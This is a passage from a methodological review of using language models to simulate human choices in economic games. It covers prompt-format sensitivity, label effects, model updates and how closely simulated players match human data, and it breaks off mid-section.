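| Change to the prompt | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
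|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona: paragraph to list | −77.7 | −75.2 | −35.7 | −1.3 |
| Persona: paragraph to table | −14.3 | −1.2* | −36.0 | −7.7 |
| Instructions: neutral to moralised | +0.8* | +19.3 | −9.0* | +2.2 |
| Instructions: neutral to risk | +3.3 | +4.7* | −7.5* | −6.7 |
| Record of play: largest difference between formats | 2.7* | 6.2 | 13.8* | 1.0* |

An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, reported that cooperation differed between the paragraph and list formats by 76 points for GPT-5.2, about 77 for Claude, 36 for Gemini and 1 for DeepSeek. Formatting still affected DeepSeek, as the table format lowered its cooperation by nearly 8 points.

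The list and the paragraph differ slightly in meaning as well as format. In the paragraph, the player focuses on its long-term payoff and everything else serves that aim, while the list makes "Stay strategic and competitive" a separate item of equal rank. However, the table repeats the list's four phrases almost word for word, and GPT-5.2 cooperated as much with the table as with the paragraph. This may be because the table labels the payoff a "Goal" and competitiveness a "Style". But Gemini cooperated equally little with the table and the list, so the labels can't explain the results in general.

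GPT-5.2 was instructed through a persona to maximise its payoff, but its average payoff was 1.48 points a round lower when the persona was written as a list than when it was written as a paragraph, a drop of about half. Readers could not tell from the list results alone whether the model was selfish or playing badly.

#### Another opponent, another ranking

Ye and colleagues also had each model play against four scripted opponents. Against one that always cooperates, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points a round more with the table than with the paragraph, and 1.46 more than with the list. A player facing this opponent earns 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so 2.00 is the largest possible difference in average score. GPT-5.2 must therefore have cooperated in practically every round with the paragraph and in none with the table. With the list, it cooperated in 73 percent of rounds (1.46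 divided by 2).

| GPT-5.2's cooperation (%) | Paragraph | List | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against a copy of itself | 98 | 23 | 97 |
| Against a partner who always cooperates | 100 | 73 | 0 |

The paragraph and the table differed by 59 points on average against the scripted opponents, but a researcher who tested only pairs of copies would conclude that the two formats are interchangeable.

With the table, GPT-5.2 behaved as a payoff-maximiser sensibly might. It was told either that its opponent was another model with the same prompt or that its opponent followed a fixed, unknown policy. A selfish player has reason to cooperate with a copy that may retaliate or reason as it does, and to exploit a partner who never retaliates. With the paragraph, GPT-5.2 did not exploit the partner with the fixed policy.

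For the list, retaliation could explain why the model cooperated so much less with its copy. Suppose two players each cooperate with probability 0.73 until either defects, after which both always defect. The chance that both cooperate in the first round is only 0.73², or about 0.53, so the first defection usually comes early, and their cooperation rate over ten rounds averages 16 percent. This example isn't fitted to the data, but it shows how retaliation can turn occasional defections into lasting mutual defection. The paragraph and the list differed by 27 points on average against scripted opponents and by 75 when GPT-5.2 played itself. Claude's and Gemini's differences also grew in self-play, while DeepSeek's shrank from 10 points to 1.

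#### Moral language and the record of play

The moralised instructions renamed the choices "Cooperate fairly" and "Exploit the other person for personal gain". This raised cooperation clearly in GPT-5.2 and slightly in DeepSeek, but not in the other two models. The risk version called cooperation "safer but vulnerable" and defection riskier. This misrepresents the game rather than just rewording it, because a defector always gets at least 1 point and a cooperator can get nothing.

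GPT-5.2's cooperation rose by 19.3 points, so it was at most 80.7 percent with the neutral instructions. In the persona experiment, the same model with the same paragraph persona cooperated in 98.2 percent of decisions. The likely reason for the discrepancy is that the two experiments used different neutral prompts. One called for "a reasonable action", and the other instructed the player to maximise its total points. If so, cooperation differed by at least 17 points between two prompts that were both meant to be neutral, almost as much as between the neutral and moralised versions.

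The format of the record of earlier rounds mattered less. The record was either a table or sentences, with or without summary statistics. Replacing the plain table with plain sentences lowered GPT-5.2's cooperation by 6.2 points. Gemini's largest difference between formats was 13.8 points, but its games varied so much that, with 30 runs, this could be either chance or a real effect of the format.

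The study tested four models, none of them among the strongest now available, and only one persona. Its results show that formatting can make a very large difference, but not how often it does.

### What a thousand runs cannot show

Suppose a researcher runs one prompt 1,000 times, each run gives one independent choice, and the model cooperates in half of them. The margin of error at the usual 95 percent level is:

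1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.031

The cooperation rate for that prompt is therefore 50 percent, give or take about 3 points. With 10,000 runs, the margin shrinks to 1 point. Neither margin reflects a 76-point difference between formats, because every run used the same format.

The researcher would learn more by spreading the same 1,000 runs over 20 wordings. Suppose the true cooperation rates of equivalent wordings have a standard deviation of 30 points. With one wording, the estimate of the average over all such wordings has a standard error of about 30 points, however many runs she collects. With 20 wordings and 50 runs of each, it is at most:

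√(30² / 20 + 50² / 1,000) ≈ 6.9 points

The first term under the root comes from the choice of wordings and the second from the random draws. Adding runs reduces only the second term, which is already small.

In repeated games, the number of decisions can overstate the amount of independent evidence. Ye and colleagues' 30 games with the list contain 600 decisions by GPT-5.2, but a defection in round two affects the eight rounds after it, so they treated each game as one observation. Their 95 percent interval for the 75-point difference runs from 62.0 to 88.3, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 35 points between games. Cooperation was nearly constant with the paragraph, so most of this variation must come from the list, where some games were probably cooperative almost throughout and most were not.

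### The names and order of the options

Renaming the two actions can change how a model plays. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), the larger models cooperated at or near 100 percent of the time when the actions were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", whatever the payoffs. When the researchers renamed them "Circle" and "Square", all four models played a noisy mixture of the two. Ye and colleagues used "Cooperate" and "Defect" in their basic prompt, which may have contributed to GPT-5.2's near-perfect cooperation when its prompt included the paragraph.

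The letters used to label actions can also affect a model's choices. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models favoured the action called A, even when the researchers reversed the order of the options and A no longer came first. Stating the model's beliefs about its opponent's strategy in the prompt largely removed this preference.

A preference for the label A could make the same model look cooperative in one experiment and selfish in another. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), A is always the cooperative action and is always listed first. In the interrogation game that Han and colleagues used to test payoff scaling, Option A is defection. The cheap-talk researchers acknowledge that they didn't swap the labels or the order, so their design can't detect this bias. Affonso's larger experiment protects against it better because it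 drew the labels from six pairs of letters, such as J and F, and shuffled the order of the options. This stops a preference for one letter from systematically favouring cooperation, though the preference still adds noise.

The order of arguments can matter too. *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (Centre for Human Progress, 2026) reports that Tennant and colleagues found four frontier models changed a moral judgment in 0 to 22 percent of cases when the same considerations came in a different order.

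The way a prompt expresses a fact can also change which information a model uses. In *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies*, Wu and Xiao (2026) asked models whether to give part of their endowment to a partner whom others had reported for keeping a donation. When the prompt gave the number of reports and the population size, responses did not detectably depend on population size. They did when the prompt also gave the corresponding percentage, which can be calculated from those two numbers.

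### New versions and silent updates

Versions of GPT-3.5 released months apart behaved differently when given altruistic personas. Cooperation in Affonso's games also changed between model generations, falling from 50.3 percent in GPT-4o mini to 6.3 percent in GPT-5 mini but rising in Google's newer Flash models.

Affonso reports that cooperation among OpenAI's models fell 33-fold, but that figure uses GPT-5 Nano as its endpoint, a smaller class of model that cooperated in 1.5 percent of decisions. Among the mini models, cooperation fell eightfold. Affonso also warns that a company moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini would get a model that defects 33 times more often, but defection slightly less than doubles, from 49.7 to 93.7 percent. That is still a large change for a company expecting the same behaviour after an upgrade.

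Not every new version brings such a change. The four larger Claude models that Affonso tested, from versions 4.5 and 4.6, cooperated at nearly the same rate. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), models wrote strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma instead of choosing move by move. Claude 4.6's results were nearly the same as its predecessor's, and a model's developer mattered more than its generation. However, the predecessor's results came from an earlier study. Claude 4.6 seemed less sensitive to noise, but the researchers note that only rerunning the older model under identical conditions could show whether that improvement is real.

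A model can even change while its name stays the same. In Wu and Xiao's donation game, the rate at which the model gave when it knew nothing about its partner rose from about 60 to 93 percent within days. Most of their conditions had only 24 decisions, which gives a rate of 60 percent a margin of error of about 20 points. Even so, a rise of 33 points is about three standard errors and unlikely to be chance alone.

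The direction of the main effects was more stable. A report that the current partner had kept a donation still reduced giving, and the same report about someone else still had no detectable effect. The reduction also held across five rewordings and in five of six models. The six models included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The size of the reduction can still change with the baseline. If the report cuts giving to zero, as it did in the main model, giving falls by 60 points from the first baseline and 93 from the second.

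The direction of an effect is not always stable either. Han and colleagues found that changing the payoff scale could reverse the effect of a persona. Wu and Xiao found that one version of a model responded strongly to percentages while another did not.

Two papers by Ye and colleagues are less reassuring, because similar simulations produced different results. Both simulate 100 users of a social network, played by GPT-5.2, and measure how much users interact with others who share their views. In the May paper, showing each user ten posts instead of five strengthened this clustering, while making users active more often had no clear effect. In the October paper, more frequent activity strengthened clustering, while the number of posts had no clear effect. Both papers used 30 runs per condition and the same values for these two settings. Changes in the analysis, the network or the model could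 explain the difference, but someone who read only the May paper would have had no reason to doubt its finding about posts.

### Averages that describe no model

Averaging over models can produce a figure that describes none of them well. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, switching from the paragraph to the list lowered cooperation by 47 points on average, but the drop was more than 75 points for GPT-5.2 and Claude, 36 for Gemini and 1 for DeepSeek.

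Opposite changes can hide each other completely. These are Affonso's figures for the two families of small models, with their averages:

| Cooperation (%) | Oldest | Middle | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI mini (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5) | 50.3 | 38.5 | 6.3 |
| Google Flash (2.0, 2.5, 3) | 8.3 | 28.5 | 56.8 |
| Average | 29.3 | 33.5 | 31.6 |

On average, cooperation appears to have changed little, although one model family nearly stopped cooperating and the other became about seven times as cooperative. An average over models is useful only to someone who will face that mixture of models. It also depends on which models the researcher included, and there is no natural population from which to sample them.

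Combining games into a single score for how "prosocial" a model is raises a similar problem. In Affonso's data, trust roughly followed cooperation, with GPT-5 Nano lowest on both and Claude Opus models highest. Affonso reports that models' demands in bargaining were unrelated to how much they cooperated, but also that OpenAI's newest models demanded more than Claude models did, which suggests some relationship. The small Llama model gave away nearly half in the dictator game but invested little in the trust game, so one generous choice need not predict another. Different games can reasonably call for different choices, though, so inconsistency across games is weaker evidence of unreliability than inconsistency across two layouts of the same game.

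### Are people more stable?

Human social preferences are somewhat stable over time. In *The Many Faces of Human Sociality* (2019), Adrian Bruhin, Ernst Fehr and Daniel Schunk had the same participants choose between divisions of money in two sessions a few months apart. They identified three types of people: strongly altruistic, moderately altruistic, and averse to having less than others. These types were stable over time, although a person may still choose differently on a particular day.

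This kind of stability has no exact counterpart in a language model. Retesting people shows whether those who were more generous than others in the first session still are in the second. Thirty runs of one prompt all sample the same system, so there are no lasting individual differences to compare. The closest equivalent is to give a model many personas and check whether the differences between them persist across runs, as the survey study did with its 340 simulated respondents. Even if they do, a model update could make every persona more generous at once, which has no equivalent in a pool of human participants.

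People are not perfectly consistent across equivalent questions either. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) gave models alternate forms of tests on sexism, racism and morality. The models' consistency between forms was mostly within the normal human range, although some small models fell below it. Consistency may be easier on attitude tests like these than in a repeated game against a partner who reacts.

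Defenders of simulation can reply that human experiments are sensitive to procedure too. Renaming the prisoner's dilemma, or describing the same payoffs as giving instead of taking, can change how often people cooperate. If this sensitivity doesn't disqualify experiments with people, it would be unfair to reject experiments with models because of it.

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* accepts the comparison but concludes that experiments with language models need routine checks like those in other fields. Researchers in those fields know that their methods are sensitive and test for it. Social scientists, for example, can repeat an analysis under every reasonable set of choices to see how often the result holds. Such checks are more necessary for language models because the same prompt can be written in so many ways.

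Another problem with the reply is that researchers can explain the effect in people better than the effect in models. Changing a game's name seems to affect people mostly by changing what they expect the other players to do. Nobody has a similar explanation for why a bulleted list makes GPT-5.2 defect. Still, the sizes of the effects are not directly comparable, because the human studies changed words that carry a social meaning, while Ye and colleagues mostly changed the layout. A fair comparison would give one group of people their instructions as a paragraph and another group the same instructions as a list.

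## How closely simulated players match human data

A model can give the same answer in every run and format and still play unlike any human. Researchers who want to use it in place of people therefore have to compare its choices with human choices, and different comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions.

### Four kinds of match

Suppose 100 people each divide 100 tokens in a dictator game. Fifty give nothing and fifty give half, so the average gift is 25. A model that always gives 25 matches this average exactly, although not one of the people gave 25. Here it is beside two other simulations of the same people:

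| Simulation | Average gift | Distance from the human distribution | Average error per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Gives 0 or 50 at random | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Gives what each person gave | 25 | 0 | 0 |

The distance, known as the Wasserstein distance, is how far the gifts would have to move, on average, to turn the simulated distribution into the human one. The random simulation produces the right mixture of gifts but assigns them to people at random. Its prediction is correct for half of the people and off by 50 for the rest, so its average error per person is 25, the same as for the model that always gives 25. If the researcher squares the errors, as many studies do, the random simulation scores worse, with an average of 1,250 against 625. A measure of individual accuracy can therefore favour a model that gives the same middling answer for everybody.

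Even the third simulation may fail when the incentives change. Suppose the experimenter triples every gift, and 20 of the people who gave nothing start giving 50. The average gift rises from 25 to 35, but a simulation that only copies each person's earlier gift still produces an average of 25. To forecast the effect of a new rule, a simulation must respond to the rule as people do, and a good match under the old rule doesn't guarantee that.

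### Average cooperation in 121 games

*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed comparison of averages. Its human data come from more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona in 2014, who played single-round games for lottery tickets. Each player got 10 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one cooperated, the cooperator got S points (0 to 10) and the defector got T (5 to 15). The 121 combinations of S and T include prisoner's dilemmas and games in which cooperating earns a player more points whatever the other player does.

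The researchers had three small open models play the same games without personas, 20 times each. They also calculated each game's Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only her own. The typical error in the table is the square root of the study's mean squared difference from the human cooperation rates.

| | Average cooperation (%) | Correlation with people | Typical error per game (points) |
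|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 0.89 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57 | 0.79 | 25 |
| Mistral 7B | 72 | 0.70 | 30 |
| Nash equilibrium | 50 | 0.78 | 31 |

The Nash equilibrium comes closest to the human average cooperation rate but has the largest error. Llama cooperates less than people overall, but its cooperation rises and falls with the payoffs in much the same way. Llama and people both cooperate most when S is at least as large as T, so that a cooperator who meets a defector earns at least as much as the defector. An earlier analysis of the festival data classified 30 percent of the players as "envious" because they cooperated only in such games.

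Part of Llama's success may come from how the researchers chose their procedure. When Llama answered with a single letter, its choices looked almost random, so the researchers had it compare the payoffs step by step and used Qwen to reject answers with faulty logic. They tried several versions of the instructions and the filter, and kept those that produced the most cooperation in the 21 of 121 games where S is at least T, because they considered cooperation the only sensible choice there. They didn't fit the model to the human results directly, but high cooperation in those games is also the most striking feature of the human results. Llama's match there is therefore weaker evidence than its match elsewhere. The filter also removed mistakes from Llama's data but not from the human data.

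When a game has only two options, the cooperation rate gives the full distribution of choices in that game, but it doesn't show how each player's choices are related across games. If half of the people always cooperate and the other half never do, the rate is 50 percent in every game. A model that picks either option with equal probability each time would produce the same rates, even though it doesn't consistently behave like either group. Llama's answers were separate draws from one model, so the study can't show whether they resemble the envious, trusting and other types among the festival's visitors.

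### Mixing personas to fit a population

Horton and colleagues define the player types in advance, using three motive personas. Each persona plays almost exactly as instructed, so the researchers combine the three in proportions they choose to fit human data.

They describe each persona by a vector, a list of numbers giving the share of its answers that pick the left-hand option in each of six dictator games. GPT-4o's efficiency persona, for example, has the vector (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0), and Charness and Rabin's participants have (0.52, 0.67, 0.27, 1, 0.78, 0.68). With E for efficiency, F for fairness and S for self-interest, the researchers look for the weights that make this quantity as small as possible:

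‖w_E · v_E + w_F · v_F + w_S · v_S − v_people‖²

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. For GPT-4o, the best weights are 0.53 for self-interest, 0.37 for efficiency and 0.10 for fairness. The table shows what this mixture predicts in three of the games if every persona follows its instruction perfectly. Each figure is the percentage of dictators choosing the first division, and each division lists the dictator's own payoff first.

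| Choice | Self-interest | Efficiency | Fairness | Mixture | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400/400 over 375/750 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 63 | 52 |
| 600/300 over 500/700 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 53 | 67 |
| 200/800 over 0/0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 90 | 100 |

#### The test on two-stage games

Horton and colleagues then tested the mixtures on games they had not used to set the weights. In these games, Person A either takes a fixed division or lets Person B choose between two others, and B chooses without knowing what A did. For each of four models, they drew 100 agents at random according to the weights and had each play every game five times in both roles. The mean squared error between the shares of agents and people choosing the left-hand option was 0.094, compared with 0.182 for the same models without personas.

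The error fell by about half, but it is still large. Its square root is 0.31, so the mixture typically missed the human share by about 31 percentage points. The calibrated agents clearly beat the uncalibrated ones, but a useful simulation should also beat a constant guess, and this one might not. If human shares were spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, predicting 50 percent for every game would give a mean squared error of 0.083. In the six dictator games, that guess has an error of 0.074.

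#### Are the weights shares of human types?

The mix of agents that matches the human data depends on the language model, so weights of 53 percent for selfishness, 37 percent for efficiency and 10 percent for fairness can't be read as the shares of people with those preferences. Matching the same data takes 51 percent self-interested and 49 percent efficient agents with Llama 3 70B, and 56 and 44 percent with both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek. None of these three mixtures contains fairness agents. Cera Palatsi and colleagues report that an early version of the study, which used GPT-3, arrived at 15 percent fairness agents.

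The personas are also more extreme than most people. Someone with a moderate concern for others might give up 25 to raise another player's payoff by 350, but refuse to give up 100 to raise it by 400. She would choose 375/750 in the first game of the table and 600/300 in the second. The self-interested persona never chooses 375/750 and the efficient persona never chooses 600/300, so the mixture has to represent her as partly self-interested and partly efficient. The fairness persona should destroy 1,000 to avoid being behind, which no participant did. A low weight on this persona shows that few people are that extreme, but it doesn't show how many dislike inequality.

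The weights are set so that one model's personas add up to human totals. Totals for each game can't identify types, because they don't show which choices came from the same person. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk followed individuals from choice to choice and found three types, none of them purely selfish. Their participants and games were different, but the contrast with a mixture that is more than half selfish is a good reason for caution.

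### Getting the spread of answers right

Another way to vary the agents is to give each one the measured traits of a real person. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino, 2025) used data from Econographics, a paid survey of 1,000 Americans that measured 21 traits, including altruism, patience, attitudes to risk and dislike of having less than others. Each of 1,000 agents received one respondent's scores, age, gender and a few other details, then played an ultimatum game over 100 coins.

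Without these personas, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered 40 coins almost every time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet most often offered 50, and all three models accepted nearly any offer above 20. With them, the models rejected more low offers, and their acceptance rates rose gradually with the offer, as people's do. The table shows how much the personas reduced the Wasserstein distance from human data, in percent, when they included all 21 traits or only six:

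| Model | Offers, 6 traits | Offers, 21 traits | Responses, 6 traits | Responses, 21 traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15 | 18 | 53 | 69 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14 | 13 | 36 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33 | 23 | 64 | 24 |

Kitadai and colleagues suggest that responders improved more than proposers because traits such as inequality aversion directly affect whether they reject an offer, while proposers must also anticipate the other player's reaction. Gemini matched human behavior more closely when given six traits than when given 21, perhaps because it took the longer list too literally.

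The personas look good partly because the baseline they were compared with was poor. The researchers set the temperature to zero, and 1,000 identical prompts at that setting can't produce much variety. Almost any 1,000 different descriptions might have spread the answers out. Testing agents with descriptions unrelated to money or fairness would show how much the traits themselves contribute. The survey respondents were not the people who had played the ultimatum game, so the experiment can test whether the distribution of choices matches, but not whether an agent plays like the respondent it is based on.

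#### A simple game that models got wrong

Other attempts to reproduce a human distribution have failed. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) used a game in which two players each ask for 11 to 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20. If she expects the other player to ask for 20, she should ask for 19 and earn 39. If she expects him to reason the same way and ask for 19, she should ask for 18, and so on. The game measures how many steps ahead people think, so it tests strategic reasoning more than generosity.

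Even purely selfish players would vary their answers in equilibrium. Asking for 20 guarantees 20 shekels, and asking for 19 must earn the same on average. This happens when the other player asks for 20 exactly 5 percent of the time, since 19 + 0.05 × 20 = 20. The same calculation gives 10 percent for 19, 15 for 18, 20 for 17 and 25 for 16, which leaves 25 percent for 15. A model that always gives the same answer therefore resembles neither people nor a population of selfish players in equilibrium.

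In early 2024, Gao and colleagues ran the game 1,000 times on each of eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The typical choice among 108 human players had been 17. Seven of the models mostly chose 19 or 20, while GPT-3.5's answers covered the whole range and were more spread out than people's. No model matched the human distribution, and the newer and larger ones were not consistently closer to it. Opus's explanations gave fairness as the reason for choosing a large number, because this would let the other player gain more.

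The researchers then tried most of the usual remedies:

- Asking for step-by-step reasoning rarely made the answers more human.
- Personas built from the demographic details of 143 real participants didn't make them more varied.
- Given a few sample answers, the models mostly copied them.
- With the original human study to consult, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 came closer to its results but still differed from them.

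Only GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on the original players' choices and reasons, produced a distribution that did not differ significantly from theirs in a statistical test. But it had trained on the same answers it had to reproduce, so the match doesn't show that it could predict other people's. A researcher who already has the human data also has little need for the simulation.

All eight models have since been superseded, and current models may do better. The result is still evidence against assuming that a model that plays like humans in a famous game will also do so in an obscure one, especially since these models could rarely recite the rules of the obscure game tested here.

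### Predicting a particular person

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to simulate individuals. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. The researchers then put each transcript in a prompt and told a model to imitate that person. The participants played the dictator game, both roles of the trust game, a public goods game and a prisoner's dilemma for real money. They played again two weeks later, which gives a benchmark, since a simulation can hardly be expected to predict people's choices better than their own earlier choices do.

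The original paper reported a correlation of 0.66 between simulated and real choices in these games. The researchers calculated it for each person across the five games, so a simulation can do well just by predicting which games lead people to choose larger amounts. Suppose most people give about 30 percent as dictators and contribute about 70 percent to a public good. A simulation that answers 30 and 70 for everybody will rank the two games correctly for most of them, even though it uses no information about any individual.

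In a heavily revised version, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, Park and colleagues also ask whether the agents can tell who gives more within each game. These are the correlations with people's choices in the first session:

| Game | Agent with demographic details | Agent with interview | The person two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Trust game, amount sent | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
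| Trust game, share returned | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Public goods game | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Average | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.44 |

A correlation of 0.11 accounts for about 1 percent of the variation between people, and a correlation of 0.44 accounts for about 19 percent. People are therefore hard to predict even from their own earlier choices, but the interviews captured very little of what was predictable.

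On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents given interviews were off by 0.28 on average, the same error as predicting the average choice for everybody. Agents given only a person's age, sex, race and politics were off by 0.27. The researchers also fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on participants' own answers. It reduced the error to 0.24 by giving nearly everyone the same answer, much like the model that always gives 25.

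The interviews did help predict answers to a general social survey, raising the share predicted correctly from 60 to 69 percent. People themselves repeated 80 percent of their answers when asked again. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

In the prisoner's dilemma, agents given only demographic details cooperated 98 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for people. Interviews lowered the agents' rate to 75 percent, but their choices still barely predicted which people would cooperate.

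Park and colleagues describe the remaining errors in the games as "hyper-rationality", a lean towards choices that earn more. This fits the public goods game, where the agents contributed between 54 and 61 percent and people contributed 74 percent, but not the trust game, where the agents sent between 51 and 59 percent and people sent 68 percent. Receivers in the trust game returned 47 percent of the tripled money on average, or about $1.41 for every dollar sent, so a selfish player who knew this would have sent everything. A simpler explanation is that the agents stayed near the model's default, which was to send half and contribute half when Opus 5.5 had no information about anyone.

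#### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a model, Centaur, on people's choices instead of describing people in a prompt. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on more than ten million choices by about 60,000 participants in 160 psychological experiments, and held back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur assigned an average probability (geometric mean) of about 64 percent to the choices those held-back participants made, compared with 56 percent for Llama without the extra training and 57 percent for psychologists' own models of the tasks.

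The main published result on economic games concerns predictions of other players' choices. In the original experiment, participants tried to predict the choices of either people or an artificial player in four such games. When Centaur took the participant's place, it predicted people's choices correctly 64 percent of the time and the artificial player's 35 percent of the time, a gap similar to the human participants'. This suggests that Centaur predicts others will play as people do, but doesn't show how it would divide money itself. Binz and colleagues also report that it predicted choices well in economic games that were not part of its training. But Gao and colleagues found that Centaur's answers in the shekel game, though varied, were unlike people's.

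Critics point out that predicting a participant's next choice is easier than simulating a whole series of choices. Centaur can base a prediction on the participant's earlier choices, which people often repeat, but in a simulation it has to continue from its own choices, so errors can build up. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found that Centaur predicted well on tasks from its training but, when it generated the choices itself, didn't reproduce the behaviour those tasks were designed to reveal.

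Binz and colleagues had anticipated this objection and run such simulations. In a two-step learning task, Centaur produced the same mixture of strategies as people, a result that even the critical *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts. The two sides disagree about another task, which measures how people explore unfamiliar options. Neither task involves sharing or cooperation, so the results don't show whether Centaur could simulate a population of players in the dictator game.

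Researchers also disagree about what good predictions would show. *Not Even Wrong* (2025), a comment by Pirolli and others, argues that Centaur models behaviour without modelling thought, and notes that before final publication the model's creators toned down their claim to have built a unified model of cognition. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports on a newer study suggesting that Centaur had learned patterns in the data instead of the tasks. Centaur's creators had not answered Live Science's questions before the article appeared. The lack of a theory matters less to someone who only wants forecasts, as long as the forecasts hold up in new experiments.

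### New rules and new experiments

Gao and colleagues also changed the rules of the shekel game. In one version, a player who asks for 20 gets the bonus if the other asks for 11. People then chose 19 more often, but GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus didn't change their answers, and GPT-3.5 moved towards 12. Another version fixed the cost of asking for less than 20, so that a player lost the same amount whichever lower number she chose. This didn't significantly change the choices of people, GPT-4 or Opus. The second version alone would make these two models look human, although they responded to neither change. A good test therefore includes one change that affects people and one that doesn't.

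Simulated effects can also go in the right direction but be far too large. Park and colleagues ran five psychological experiments, on subjects such as blame and fairness, with both their participants and their agents. The effects among agents with interviews correlated at 0.91 with those among people, but were typically about five times as large. The correlation doesn't reflect this difference in size, because multiplying every effect by five leaves it unchanged. In the four experiments with a clear human effect, a researcher who used the simulated results to choose a sample size would recruit between 3 and 20 people per group, but would need between 21 and 145 to detect the real effects.

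Unpublished experiments are the fairest test because a model can't have read their results. Park and colleagues cite one by Peng and colleagues, who built "digital twins" from more than 500 survey answers per person and tested them on 19 new studies. These twins did barely better than twins given only demographic details. More encouragingly, Horton and colleagues report that Manning and Horton used calibrated mixtures to improve predictions in new settings that had no human data.

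Other simulations have produced predictions that have not yet been tested on people. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) compared agents with human data from a public goods game, then let the agents talk before each round. The agents cooperated more, but people would need to play the same version to show whether they would too.

Cera Palatsi and colleagues' study has the word "predict" in its title, but no people had played its new games when it appeared. The study extended S and T to 20, which added 320 games to the original 121, and registered Llama's predictions for them in advance. Some of these games would clearly separate Llama's forecast from the Nash equilibrium. When S is 18 and T is 20, the equilibrium cooperation rate is 57 percent, and swapping the two numbers raises it only to 65 percent. Llama's results imply that the swap would move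 cooperation from low to high, because it makes S larger than T.

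## What a simulated preference can be evidence for

Llama's forecasts for those 320 untried games are useful only if there is some reason to expect people to play as the model does. Horton and colleagues offer one. They argue that a language model is an implicit model of human beings, a *Homo silicus*, because of the text it learns from and the way developers train it. Broken into steps, the argument is:

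1. Human text records how people make choices.
2. Training on that text captures regularities in those choices.
3. A persona prompt picks out the regularities that apply to the people of interest.
4. The model's answer therefore tells us something about what those people would do.

Some of the text states regularities outright, such as social science papers reporting that many people care about fairness. Other text shows them in passing. A verse in Proverbs describes a buyer who criticizes the goods and then boasts about the bargain, which illustrates a problem that economists later modeled.

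The conclusion is only that the answers are informative, so it can hold despite some error at each step. How much error is tolerable depends on what the researcher wants to do with the answers.

### Who writes, and about what

People who publish text are not a random sample of humanity. Horton and colleagues reply that economists' questions usually don't require a representative sample. People everywhere tend to buy less of something when its price rises, so it hardly matters whose purchases the model has read about. This reply is weaker for social preferences, which differ a good deal between people. A third of Charness and Rabin's students gave up 100 for the other player, and a model that had learned mainly from people like them would misrepresent the students as a group.

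Another objection is that text records what people say, while economists generally trust what people do. The reply is that the internet also contains purchases, ratings and frank advice on how to bargain. For example, one author's parent, who runs a construction company, reads upside down in negotiations because the other side often has its limit written on a sheet of paper. That tactic is now described online, so models can learn it too. But Park and colleagues' interviews barely helped to predict who would give more in a game, so what people say about themselves can still be a poor guide to what they do with money.

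A third worry is that a model averages everything it has read. Horton and colleagues answer that it works more like a random number generator. If millions of people reported random numbers between 0 and 1, a model trained on the reports would return many different numbers, not 0.5 every time. That fairly describes the initial training, but finished models often behave differently. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites six studies in which models' answers varied less than people's.

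### Remembered experiments and the snow-shovel study

A model that has read about an experiment may repeat the result without having learned anything about how people choose. Horton and colleagues reply that reading a study doesn't make a model repeat it, as their dictators without personas showed. They also argue that memorising can be useful. A weak student of game theory memorises that both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma, while a better one memorises what an equilibrium is and can find it in a new game. A researcher has to change the question to learn which student a model resembles.

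In 1986, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked Canadians about a hardware store that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a storm. About 82 percent called this unfair or very unfair. Horton and colleagues asked GPT-4 the same question, using six political personas, from socialist to libertarian, and four new prices between $16 and $100. They collected 100 answers for each combination of persona and price. The left-leaning personas always judged the $20 price unfair or very unfair, and the personas on the right were more accepting. In about half of the combinations, all 100 answers were the same.

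The researchers then ran the study again with three sets of new prompts:

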